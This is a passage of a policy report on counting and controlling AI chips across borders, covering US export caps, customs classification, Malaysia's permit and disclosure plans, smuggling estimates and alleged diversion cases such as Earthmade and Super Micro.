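| Ordinary licences, after an agreement with the US government | Up to 100,000 per country | Yes |
| Small-order exception | 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
| National validated end user, a company approved for one country | 320,000 per company by the end of 2027 | No |
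| Universal validated end user, a company from the US or an allied country approved for worldwide use | 7% of the company's computing power in any one country | No |

The legal cap was 790 million TPP. BIS would normally approve licences below it and refuse them above it. To double the cap, a government had to align its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies approved for worldwide use had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in the United States and the 18 favoured countries, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

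BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a planned dashboard that would have shown a running total for each country. The total would have been a poor measure of a country's stock because it counted licences, leaving out chips that arrived by other routes and all chips that arrived before 2025. If BIS had licensed 40,000 H100-equivalents to a country, five buyers had each imported 1,700 under the exception, and an approved US cloud company had installed 60,000 there, the dashboard would have shown 40,000, while the country could have had 108,500.

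The White House said the cap would leave enough technology for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. Its fact sheet did not estimate how much those users needed, and the cap was the same for every country in the group. It would have allowed India, with over 1.4 billion people, one chip for about every 29,000 residents, and Malta, with about 560,000 people, one for every 11.

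Security seems to have shaped the numbers more than need did. BIS wrote that its three-year plan would reduce the risks from the uncontrolled spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips. According to Steptoe, the limits for national validated end users were meant to keep data centres in the middle group at least 12 months behind what the leading models required. Goujon and colleagues inferred two further aims, to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure and to stop chips from reaching China.

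A fixed cap also becomes outdated quickly. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s had the same processing performance as about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, and it expected the number of chips to halve again by 2027. The permitted computing power stays the same, but the country's share of the world total falls as that total grows, though CSIS describes the cap itself as shrinking. A cap of 50,000 H100s is about 0.33% of Epoch AI's figure of 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026. If the world total grew 2.6-fold over the following year, the share would fall to 0.13%.

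A quantity of chips that is too small for a dangerous project this year may be enough in two years, even if the country's declared need has not changed. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) notes that reproducing a known AI capability tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve. BIS declined to set allowances beyond 2027 because the technology and the security situation were changing.

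Think tanks, industry and affected countries criticised the rule. ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank, called it "overdesigned, yet underinformed" in *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). Oracle's *America Last* (2025) argued that it would create demand for Chinese products. CSIS reports that Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7% limit, which gave the company its own reason to object. Goujon and colleagues pointed out that the rule split the European Union's single market because only some member states were in the favoured group. Some AI companies supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

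On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule. BIS cited the burden on industry, the effect on American innovation and the resentment of countries with "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, in a regulation on remote access to chips. In that regulation, BIS noted that the earlier rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two sides' forecasts, that the caps would reduce smuggling or that they would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers, therefore remain untested.

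### Limits tied to US sales or to the size of an order

The January 2026 rule that opened case-by-case review for sales of chips such as the H200 to China instead ties the permitted quantity to US shipments. For each chip model, exporters may ship to China and Macau no more than half the total processing performance they ship to customers in the United States, so one H200 may go to China for every two that go to American buyers.

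This ceiling rises and falls with American purchases of the H200, regardless of Chinese demand. If US companies switch to newer models, fewer H200s can go to China, however much Chinese hospitals or universities want them. The limit is easier to calculate than a national need, because officials only have to compare two sets of shipments.

The rule also requires the exporter to certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers. The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and the chips must not go to military or weapons-related uses. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, but testing can only confirm their performance, not how the buyer will later use them.

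Two months later, the press reported a draft that would have applied more widely and made the conditions stricter as buyers sought more computing power. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes its three levels:

- Up to 1,000 GB300s, an exporter would get faster approval.
- For larger orders, the buyer would need clearance from the Commerce Department before the exporter applied for a licence. The buyer would also have to disclose its business activities and accept inspections by US officials.
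- From 200,000 GB300s for one organisation in one country, governments would probably have to negotiate directly and give security assurances. The operator would also have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

By CSIS's conversion, the draft's top level began at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, 15 times the Diffusion Rule's national cap. The draft's requirements for buyers rose with the possible harm from their projects and did not depend on how much computing power a country needed. The investment condition, however, had more to do with American industry than with safety. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026, and a US official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

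### Four designs for a declaration

An international system could use parts of these rules without the American conditions attached. It has at least four options:

| Design | What the state or buyer submits | What officials must judge | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling based on need | A national estimate and the reasoning behind it | Whether the estimate is reasonable | Drug estimates |
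| Fixed quota | Nothing beyond records of purchases | Whether the total exceeds the quota | AI Diffusion Rule |
| Purpose of each project | A description of the users and the work | Whether the purpose is acceptable and believable | End-use certifications for H200s |
| Capacity, with no test of need | The number of chips, their models and the power available | Whether the figures are complete and accurate | Malaysia's planned disclosure rules |

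A ceiling based on need would give every government a reason to exaggerate its need. Unlike unused morphine, which has little value to a health ministry, spare computing power is useful to almost any government, and a high ceiling also leaves room for resale. Reviewers could still test parts of a claim, much as the methyl bromide specialists did. Suppose the invented country above declares its high estimate of 281,000 H100-equivalents. The reviewers find that only half of the planned power has a grid connection, which reduces the claim to about 141,000. They then find that signed contracts support an AI share of 50% instead of 80%, which reduces it to 88,000. These checks remove about two-thirds of the claim without requiring the reviewers to decide what the chips are for, but they would still have to decide whether the remaining customers count as legitimate.

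A fixed quota avoids that argument. Officials only need a running total, and a country can't gain anything by inflating its plans. But a single number suits hardly any country, as India and Malta show. Negotiators could adjust the quota for population, economic output or electricity supply, but each favours different countries, and none measures the need for AI chips.

Asking for the purpose of each project makes more sense for large projects than for small ones. A project with 200,000 chips needs a building, a power supply and known customers, which inspectors can compare with the stated purpose. They could not do this for every clinic and start-up. The owner can also change the purpose after delivery, so later checks are still needed.

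A declaration of capacity requires facts that already exist or soon will. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If other countries did the same and shared their figures, exporters could compare the import totals with their own export totals. Such a system would give other governments a chance to notice a build-up and ask about it, though it would not stop a country from acquiring a million chips.

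For cross-border accounts, the most workable of these arrangements seems to be for every country to declare its computing capacity, along with the purpose of the largest projects. Countries could start without agreeing on how much computing power anyone needs. Those that wanted limits could add them later, with better data than American officials had in 2025.

### Objections to judging need

Many governments would regard any outside judgment of their need as an intrusion. CSIS makes this point about the Diffusion Rule, arguing that telling a country it was never likely to lead in AI is quite different from telling it that it may not try. Exporters already decide who gets chips, so a treaty would at least give importing countries a say and a right to appeal. That would help countries that now face unilateral controls, but it would offer little to the favoured ones. Armed forces present a further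 difficulty. The drug treaty's exemption for special government stocks does little to weaken that system, because armies need limited quantities of morphine. A similar exemption for chips could cover exactly the programmes that worry other states.

Poorer countries have reason to fear that officials would treat low use as low need, as can happen with opioid painkillers. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports that Europe and North America have 60% of installed servers but 17% of the world's population. A ceiling based on current use would preserve that gap. A system could instead give every country a minimum allowance without testing its need, and let it raise its estimate during the year. Defenders of the Diffusion Rule also said that few countries in the middle group had large plans. CSIS's figures partly support them, since only four countries in that group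 had more than 1 GW of planned AI data-centre capacity. But one gigawatt could run roughly 640,000 H100s on the assumptions used above, almost 13 times the basic allowance, so those four countries would have depended on the approved companies for most of their chips.

Because of this dependence, critics complain that allowances protect companies that are already large. Brookings warned that a few approved American cloud providers would decide which countries got scarce chips and would lobby to keep their privileges. CSIS expected data-centre owners in the middle group to lease their buildings to US companies, because waiting for approval of a local operator could leave them with loan payments and no income. Small buyers could have used the small-order exception, and the White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell within it. However, the number of orders is a poor guide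 to the number of chips, and a start-up that needed 5,000 chips would have been well over the limit. Reserving part of each allowance for new companies would help more, though officials would have to choose among them. A declaration of capacity largely avoids the problem, because nobody has to win an allocation, but the paperwork would still burden small operators more than large ones.

False precision is the hardest objection to answer for any system that sets a ceiling. CSIS's table converts the cap into 6,373.32 chips of a type expected in 2027, even though CSIS warns that future performance is uncertain. An official could make the same mistake by entering 83,000 on a form when the true figure could be anywhere between 2,100 and 83,000.

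Supporters of estimates can reply that a rough figure can still reveal very large gaps. If a country declares a need for 20,000 to 40,000 chips and its partners' records show 300,000, somebody should ask why. This works only when the range is fairly narrow. A country that declared anything up to 281,000 could receive 100,000 for its own use and pass on another 150,000 without exceeding its estimate. Governments could narrow the range by publishing each of their assumptions, including the power connected, the chip models on order and the share for foreign customers. Reviewers could then check each one at the end of the year and allow a smaller margin of error in the next estimate.

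## What do today's export and import records show about AI chips?

Today's export and import records often show who sold a shipment, where it first went and what it was worth. Officials can't reliably use them to count the AI chips a country has imported, because international customs codes do not separate AI chips from other electronics and companies hold most of the detailed records.

### What each record contains

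Suppose a US company sells 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data centre in Malaysia and ships them from California. Six kinds of record could cover some or all of the 800 chips:

| Record | Typical contents | Who can see it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electronic export filing | Seller, final recipient, destination, date, port, customs code, export-control category, quantity, value, any licence | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs | Later sales, and goods that leave from a factory abroad |
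| Licence application | Product, quantity, end user, stated purpose | The applicant and US officials | Whether the goods ever left |
| Commercial invoice | Buyer, seller, model, quantity, price | Both companies, and customs officers at the border | Where the buyer will install the goods |
| Bill of lading or air waybill | Sender, recipient, route, number of packages, weight | The carrier, both companies and customs officers | Usually the number of chips in each package |
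| Import entry | Importer, country of origin, customs code, quantity, value | The importing country's customs service, which publishes only totals | Chips per server, and movements after entry |
| Warehouse log | Items received, often with serial numbers | The warehouse or data-centre operator | Anything that went to another site |

The exporter or its freight forwarder must submit the US filing before the goods leave, and receives a transaction number as proof. For a shipment of 100 servers, the quantity on the filing would probably be 100, since the product is a server. An official who wanted the number of chips would have to look up the server model on the invoice.

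A licence application would give more detail about the end user, but exporters file one only when the rules require it. BIS introduced a general licence requirement in November 2026 for advanced chips going to Malaysia, so many earlier shipments have no application. A licence also doesn't show how many chips were shipped, because a company may receive a licence for 800 chips and ship only 500.

Records are less complete after chips are resold. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller's customers do with the chips only if they know the reseller intends to divert them. These companies must ask questions if a deal looks suspicious and may not deliberately avoid information. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but American officials may need another government's help to see their files. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest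 tracing a random sample of chips through the documents, mainly to check what US companies and their foreign subsidiaries sell directly.

### Why customs codes mix AI chips with other electronics

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of product codes that nearly all trading countries use. The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere, and each country can add more digits of its own. AI chips can fall under at least four of the six-digit codes:

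| Code | Official category | AI product it can cover | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | A bare AI chip | Phone processors, controllers for cars and washing machines |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories for computers | An accelerator board | Motherboards, memory modules |
| 8471.80 | Other units for computers | An accelerator board, if officials regard it as a separate unit | Other add-on units |
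| 8471.50 | Processing units | A complete AI server | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |

The same chip can be recorded under several of these codes. It may leave a packaging plant as a processor, cross the next border on a board and reach its final country in a server. Adding up the trade under all four codes would count such a chip more than once, but using only 8542.31 would miss most of the chips that arrive in servers.

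Boards are the hardest product to classify. US tariff notices have put graphics "accelerator modules" under 8473.30, but a customs official in another country could reasonably choose 8471.80 for a similar board. If Taiwan recorded $100 million of board exports under 8473.30 and the importing country recorded them under 8471.80, the two countries' records would differ by $100 million under each code, even though every board had arrived.

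Export-control categories identify AI chips more precisely than customs codes do. The US categories 3A090 and 4A090 depend on a chip's performance, including its TPP, and Malaysia's category 3U090 copies the scope of 3A090, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. Exporters put the US category in their filings, so American officials can search those filings for controlled chips leaving the United States. Published trade statistics, however, use customs codes. When Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of its export licensing for AI chips, it gave the tariff line as "00", according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), so that entry can't be used to find the chips in trade data.

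Governments could fix part of this without waiting for a new international code. They could add national digits for servers with AI chips and require importers to declare the model and the number of chips in each server. Customs officers would still depend on the importer's description, since they cannot judge a processor's performance by looking at the box.

### How well do the two sides' figures match?

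A small percentage difference between two large trading partners' records can equal the value of many AI chips. For 2024, Taiwan's finance ministry recorded about $111 billion of goods exports to the United States, and the US Census Bureau recorded about $116 billion of imports from Taiwan. The gap of $5 billion is less than 5%, but it would buy about 147,000 H100 chips at their release price of $34,000. Nothing suggests that the gap consists of AI chips, but a gap too small to matter much to an economist could be important in a search for a hidden data centre.

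Those figures also cover all goods, so agreement at that level is weak evidence that the records for any one code agree. The boards in the example above would make two codes disagree without changing the total. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out.

Taiwan records exports by destination, while the United States records imports by country of origin. If a Taiwanese factory sends boards to Mexico and a plant there builds them into servers for Texas, Taiwan records an export to Mexico. The United States may record the servers as Mexican, if the work in Mexico was extensive enough to change their origin, or as Taiwanese if it was not. In the second case, the United States records an import from Taiwan with no matching Taiwanese export to the United States.

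Many countries also include freight and insurance in the value of imports but leave them out of exports, which makes the importer's figure larger. This does not explain the gap between Taiwan and the United States, because the usual US import figure excludes those costs.

Close agreement between two countries' figures can result simply from how governments collect the data. Since 1990, the United States and Canada have exchanged import records, and each uses the other's to compile most of its own export statistics. Their figures match well because they come largely from the same forms, so this kind of agreement could not serve as a check in a system of declarations.

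Even a perfect match in dollars would leave the number of chips open. Imagine that a country imports $360 million of goods under 8471.50. With invented but plausible prices, the shipment could be any of these:

| Contents | Price per unit | Units | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | $12,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Servers with eight H100s | $300,000 | 1,200 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
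| Racks with 72 GB300s | $3.6 million | 100 | 7,200 | about 27,000 |

The number of units helps rule out the first case, since an ordinary web server costs far less than $300,000. Analysts can use the average price this way when a country's imports consist mostly of one product, but it works badly for a monthly total that mixes all three. Prices also change with demand, discounts and the amount of memory and networking equipment in each server.

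### Sales billed to Singapore

Company accounts can also help trace chips, but the country listed for a sale may only be where the customer receives its bills. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, about 18% of its total. That is enough to buy several hundred thousand H100s, but the products sold may have gone to other countries.

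Nvidia said in the same report that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing and that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue, or under $2.6 billion. At least $21 billion of the products billed to Singapore therefore went to other countries. Multinational companies often have one regional office handle purchases, so this alone is not a sign of smuggling.

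In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said that customers based in the United States accounted for over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter. That makes it less likely that this revenue included hidden sales to Chinese companies, but it doesn't show where the chips are. An American cloud company can be billed in Singapore, have its servers built in Taiwan and run them in Malaysia. The shipping address may not show where the chips are either, because Nvidia may have sent them to a factory that built them into servers for a third country.

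BIS has already written a rule that requires better information than this. The limit on H200 sales to China described earlier depends on how many of the chips the exporter has shipped to customers "for end use in the United States". A seller could not work that out from billing addresses, so it would have to ask its customers where they intend to use the chips. An international system could collect the same information for every country.

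### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has become a major location for data centres, and its government has faced American pressure to stop companies from sending restricted chips on to China. On 14 July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that all exports, transhipments and transits of these US chips required a permit, with immediate effect. The statement did not mention imports.

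The legal text was narrower than the announcement. It used a clause of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers items missing from the ordinary control list that someone might use for weapons of mass destruction. A company that knows of or has reason to suspect such a use must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead, and they then decide whether it needs a permit. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, concludes that on a plain reading a company with no such suspicion need not give notice. The firm adds that the ministry might still demand notice in every case.

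The announcement concerned chips of US origin, but the directive applies to chips from any country if they meet its technical thresholds. A company applying for a permit must attach a re-export licence from the originating country and the manufacturer's export-control classification. Malaysian officials could compare these documents with American records, which would make permit files a good source for reconciliation.

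However, the file would cover only companies that came forward. An exporter that decided its Chinese customer wanted the chips for a chatbot could argue that it had no duty to notify. Baker McKenzie thought it unclear how closely the ministry would examine such sales to Chinese technology companies. The penalties are heavy enough to deter some people from ignoring the duty. A company that deliberately breaks it faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, and an individual faces up to 10 years in prison.

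The rule covered only chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, so it did not provide a starting count of the chips already in the country. An official notified that 500 chips were leaving could not have told from the permit files whether the company had imported 500 or 5,000.

### The plan to make data centres disclose their chips

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan for the disclosure law mentioned in the previous section. The government wanted to know each data centre's GPU imports, electricity use, operator and location. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the 117 approved projects had begun operating. Johari also said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported GPUs and later re-exported them.

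Six days later, he was more cautious, saying he had not yet seen documents showing that tenants had traded the chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Investigators would ask the customs department for shipping manifests and declarations, and try to find out who had re-exported chips, when and how many. The next day, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported that customs and enforcement agencies would help with the review. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* adds that Malaysia was investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that denies American allegations that it evaded export controls.

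The lack of documents is weak evidence that no re-exports took place. An honest exporter who did not suspect a weapons use may not have notified the ministry, and a smuggler would not have. The customs department may have export declarations, but a server declared as an ordinary computer would be hard to spot among the country's large electronics exports.

Johari then narrowed the disclosure plan, saying it would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). This makes sense if the aim is to enforce American restrictions, and it spares operators some paperwork, but it is less useful for counting a country's chips. A site with 5,000 controlled chips and 3,000 others would report only 5,000. If the United States later raised the performance threshold for its controls, some of those 5,000 could drop out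 of the next report even though they were still at the site.

The plan would not produce data quickly, because the Digital Ministry did not expect to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament until 2027, subject to government approval. Johari said the trade ministry was already gathering customer information, but some operators may not have it. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said operators had never before had to disclose such information and most had confidentiality agreements with their clients. He pointed especially to colocation companies, which provide the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. Tan suggested a secure, confidential reporting channel that would let the government identify the relevant sites without exposing commercial secrets.

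Malaysia also has economic reasons to be cautious. Data centres made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A demanding registry could slow some of those projects, though operators might accept it if it helped them keep buying American chips.

### "We do not even know who is importing these chips"

On 1 December 2026, Johari told Malaysia's Parliament that officials lacked the information to enforce US restrictions. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's AI chips. Malaysian officials wanted to use the list to create records in a public registry and monitor whether anyone later shipped the equipment elsewhere. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia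 AI chip importers list* (2026) also reports that the authorities had no proper records of chip customers.

The customs codes probably explain this, even though somebody has to complete an import entry when goods arrive. Malaysia's customs department should know who imported goods under 8471.50, but that list would include buyers of ordinary servers and desktop computers. The named importer might also be a logistics firm or a tenant instead of the data-centre operator. The entries are of limited use to the trade ministry until it can pick out the AI servers.

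The US government could help, but it may not have a complete list either. Its export filings omit servers that went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Its licence files will be more useful for shipments after the November 2026 rule than for earlier ones, though that rule exempts certain companies with US ties. For older shipments, American officials would have to ask Nvidia, the server builders and their distributors, and the resulting list could still omit small resellers.

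To reconcile the records, Malaysia would need the chip models, quantities, delivery dates and preferably serial numbers, as well as a list of names. For example, American data might show that one company received 800 chips, and Malaysian customs might have an entry for 100 servers, which agrees if each server has eight chips. If the data centre then reports only 760 chips, officials would know to ask that company about the other 40, or five servers' worth.

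They could do this only if the data centre counted its own equipment, since a registry copied from the American figures would always match them. Officials can use the buyer list to decide where to look, but the number of chips in Malaysia has to come from Malaysian customs officers, operators or inspectors.

### The inventory reports that the United States dropped

For one group of foreign sites, the United States had created the kind of record that Malaysia lacked. In October 2024, BIS opened its Data Center Validated End User programme, which let approved data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?*, applicants had to provide, among other things, a customer list, a detailed cybersecurity plan and information about any links to restricted organisations.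 Approved operators had to accept on-site inspections.

BIS could use the operators' inventory logs and half-yearly reports to compare the chips exporters had shipped with those the operators still had. If exporters had shipped 8,000 chips to a site and its operator reported 7,500 in stock and 100 scrapped, BIS would have known to ask about the other 400. Ordinary export filings could not have revealed that gap.

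A restriction on transfers under the Data Center Validated End User authorisation made chips easier to account for. According to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program*, the authorisation let an approved company move chips only to another of its own approved sites, not to anyone else in the same country. An operator therefore could not explain a fall in its inventory by saying it had sold servers to another local company under the same authorisation.

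The programme covered only companies that chose to apply and passed the review, so it could not have given a national total. It also relied on operators' own counts, although inspectors could check them. Still, the reports were a workable model for declaring stocks, and other governments could have asked operators for the same information.

BIS removed the authorisation in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That ended the standing requirement for inventory logs and half-yearly reports, though BIS can still attach reporting conditions to individual licences. The new rule focuses more on who uses the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Those records may help show whether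 a Chinese company is renting the servers, but they need not include a count of the chips in the building.

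## How many chips have gone missing, and would matched records have shown it?

Nobody has counted the AI chips that smugglers have taken into China. Estimates range from a few hundred chips in 2023 to about 660,000 H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025. Matching one country's exports with another's imports would probably have missed most of the large cases that prosecutors and journalists describe, because the chips reached the country named on the papers and then disappeared. Counting the chips at their declared address would have caught more of these cases, though prosecutors allege that in one case dummy servers stood in for the real ones.

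### Estimates of smuggling into China

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. They also simulated how many chips a determined effort could smuggle and got thousands to tens of thousands a year, although different assumptions gave results from the hundreds to the hundreds of thousands. They had very few known cases to work from and acknowledged that the analysis involved "many subjective assessments".

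By 2025, journalists had reported much larger deals. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), also for CNAS, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The main part of their model multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Wall Street Journal reporters had found about 70 vendors and verified 25 of them, so Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 vendors. Their range for each vendor's sales was roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

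The estimate depends mostly on sales per vendor. News reports suggested that vendors sold an average of about 200 chips a year, which would total only 15,000 for 75 vendors. Values from the middle of both ranges, about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each, give 117,000, close to the published median. Grunewald and Fist chose the wider range because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because bigger operations may go unreported. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes the estimate about eight times larger.

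Their model also includes cloud companies that act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting at least 40% of them. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route alongside the vendors in 2024. They warned that their method may understate how hard smuggling is, because they focused on the ways it could succeed.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 together and combines two methods. For the diversion method, researchers listed the cases they could find in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

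Suppose 150,000 of those H100-equivalents really reached China. If they represent 25% of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. At 10%, it is 1.5 million, and at 80%, it is about 190,000. Epoch AI's results for this method are similar, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

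The resale method, which is based on the Chinese black market, gives a median estimate of 700,000. Its ranges for the number of vendors in 2024, and for their sales over most of the period, come from CNAS, so it isn't an independent check on the CNAS estimate. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, also started from CNAS's 2024 figure to estimate a total through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Middle | Range | Main basis |
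|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands | Judgement, with few known cases |
| Grunewald and Fist, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Reports about vendors, scaled up |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's 2024 figure, projected forward |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged cases and reports about vendors, both scaled up |

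### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the gap between CNAS's 140,000 and Epoch AI's 660,000 arises because the two estimates cover different periods and use different units. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips. The rest of its total is for 2025, in which it estimates that smugglers moved another 280,000 chips. About half of those were newer Blackwell models, so the 280,000 chips count as 480,000 H100-equivalents. None of the estimates in the table includes chips outside China that Chinese companies rent.

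The change in CNAS's own estimates is harder to explain by differences in definition. In 2023, its researchers gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times as high. By then they had reports from several news organisations and 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese websites. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist considered the data patchy and expected some of the offers to be fake.

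Epoch AI's list of alleged cases has the firmest basis, but nearly 90% of its total comes from two companies, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000). No court has established either figure, and without them the total would fall to about 30,000. The evidence for tens of thousands of smuggled chips is therefore fairly good, but a total in the hundreds of thousands depends on unproven allegations and on guesses about what investigators have missed. Those guesses may be right, since a scheme can take years to come to light.

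Even the smaller number would matter to a treaty that limits training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. It would also forbid groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 1,000 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. A country with 30,000 undeclared H100s could do 30 such runs at once.

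### Diversions that trade records have revealed

Investigators have found some diverted chips in ordinary trade data. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that works from public records, found six shipments to two Chinese companies. It traced 24 A100s, the model before the H100, from a company in Vietnam to one in Hong Kong.

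Comparing a country's imports with its re-exports works well in these cases and doesn't require inspecting buildings. The records show restricted chips entering a country where their sale was legal and similar chips leaving for a place where it was illegal.

But the method finds only goods that somebody described correctly. The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 400 H100s at their release price, or about 0.1% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS considers its total almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the available documents. Some Chinese sellers have told reporters that they label chips as other goods. If the exporter and the importer use the same false label, their records still match.

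### The Earthmade case

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles, and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that he and his partners told manufacturers the customers were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on to China. The Justice Department stressed that these are only allegations and that he is presumed innocent, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*.

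One shipment gives enough detail to test the different comparisons. In January 2024, Earthmade allegedly ordered 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, the order included 216 chips. A packing list showed that the servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Exporters did not need a US licence to send them there.

US export records and Malaysian import records could both have shown 27 servers, in which case reconciling them would have revealed no discrepancy. If the servers only changed planes in Malaysia, the Malaysian import entry might have been missing, but officials could easily have attributed the gap to ordinary transit trade.

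Malaysia's re-export records would have revealed the diversion if the freight company had declared the servers accurately when they left. A count at the named customer would have been more dependable, because an inspector would have found no servers where there should have been 27, unless somebody had arranged substitutes.

Officials might not have needed a count. Prosecutors say one of the partners later emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers had gone to China. If so, someone in Malaysia's government had information that contradicted the American paperwork. A routine exchange between the two governments could have revealed the contradiction within weeks, but the arrest came more than two and a half years after the order.

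Earthmade allegedly received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A shipping company can pay for goods on a customer's behalf, but a bank or auditor could still have asked why the payers were different from the declared users. Customs totals would not have prompted that question, because they don't record who paid.

Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) review this case and other recent diversions in *5G CATS*, and note that investigators pieced them together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. The Earthmade case also shows why Epoch AI had to allow for undetected smuggling. The alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, but the company is not in Epoch AI's April 2026 list of cases.

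### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of Super Micro, the American server builder, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, Fortune (2026) reported. The indictment names three men with ties to the company. Prosecutors say that the servers went to an intermediary and that brokers then sent most of them to China. They allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the full amount was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

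The sales to Company-1 produced real orders, invoices and deliveries, so export and import totals would probably have matched, as in the Earthmade case. Re-export records would have helped only if the brokers had declared what they were sending and where.

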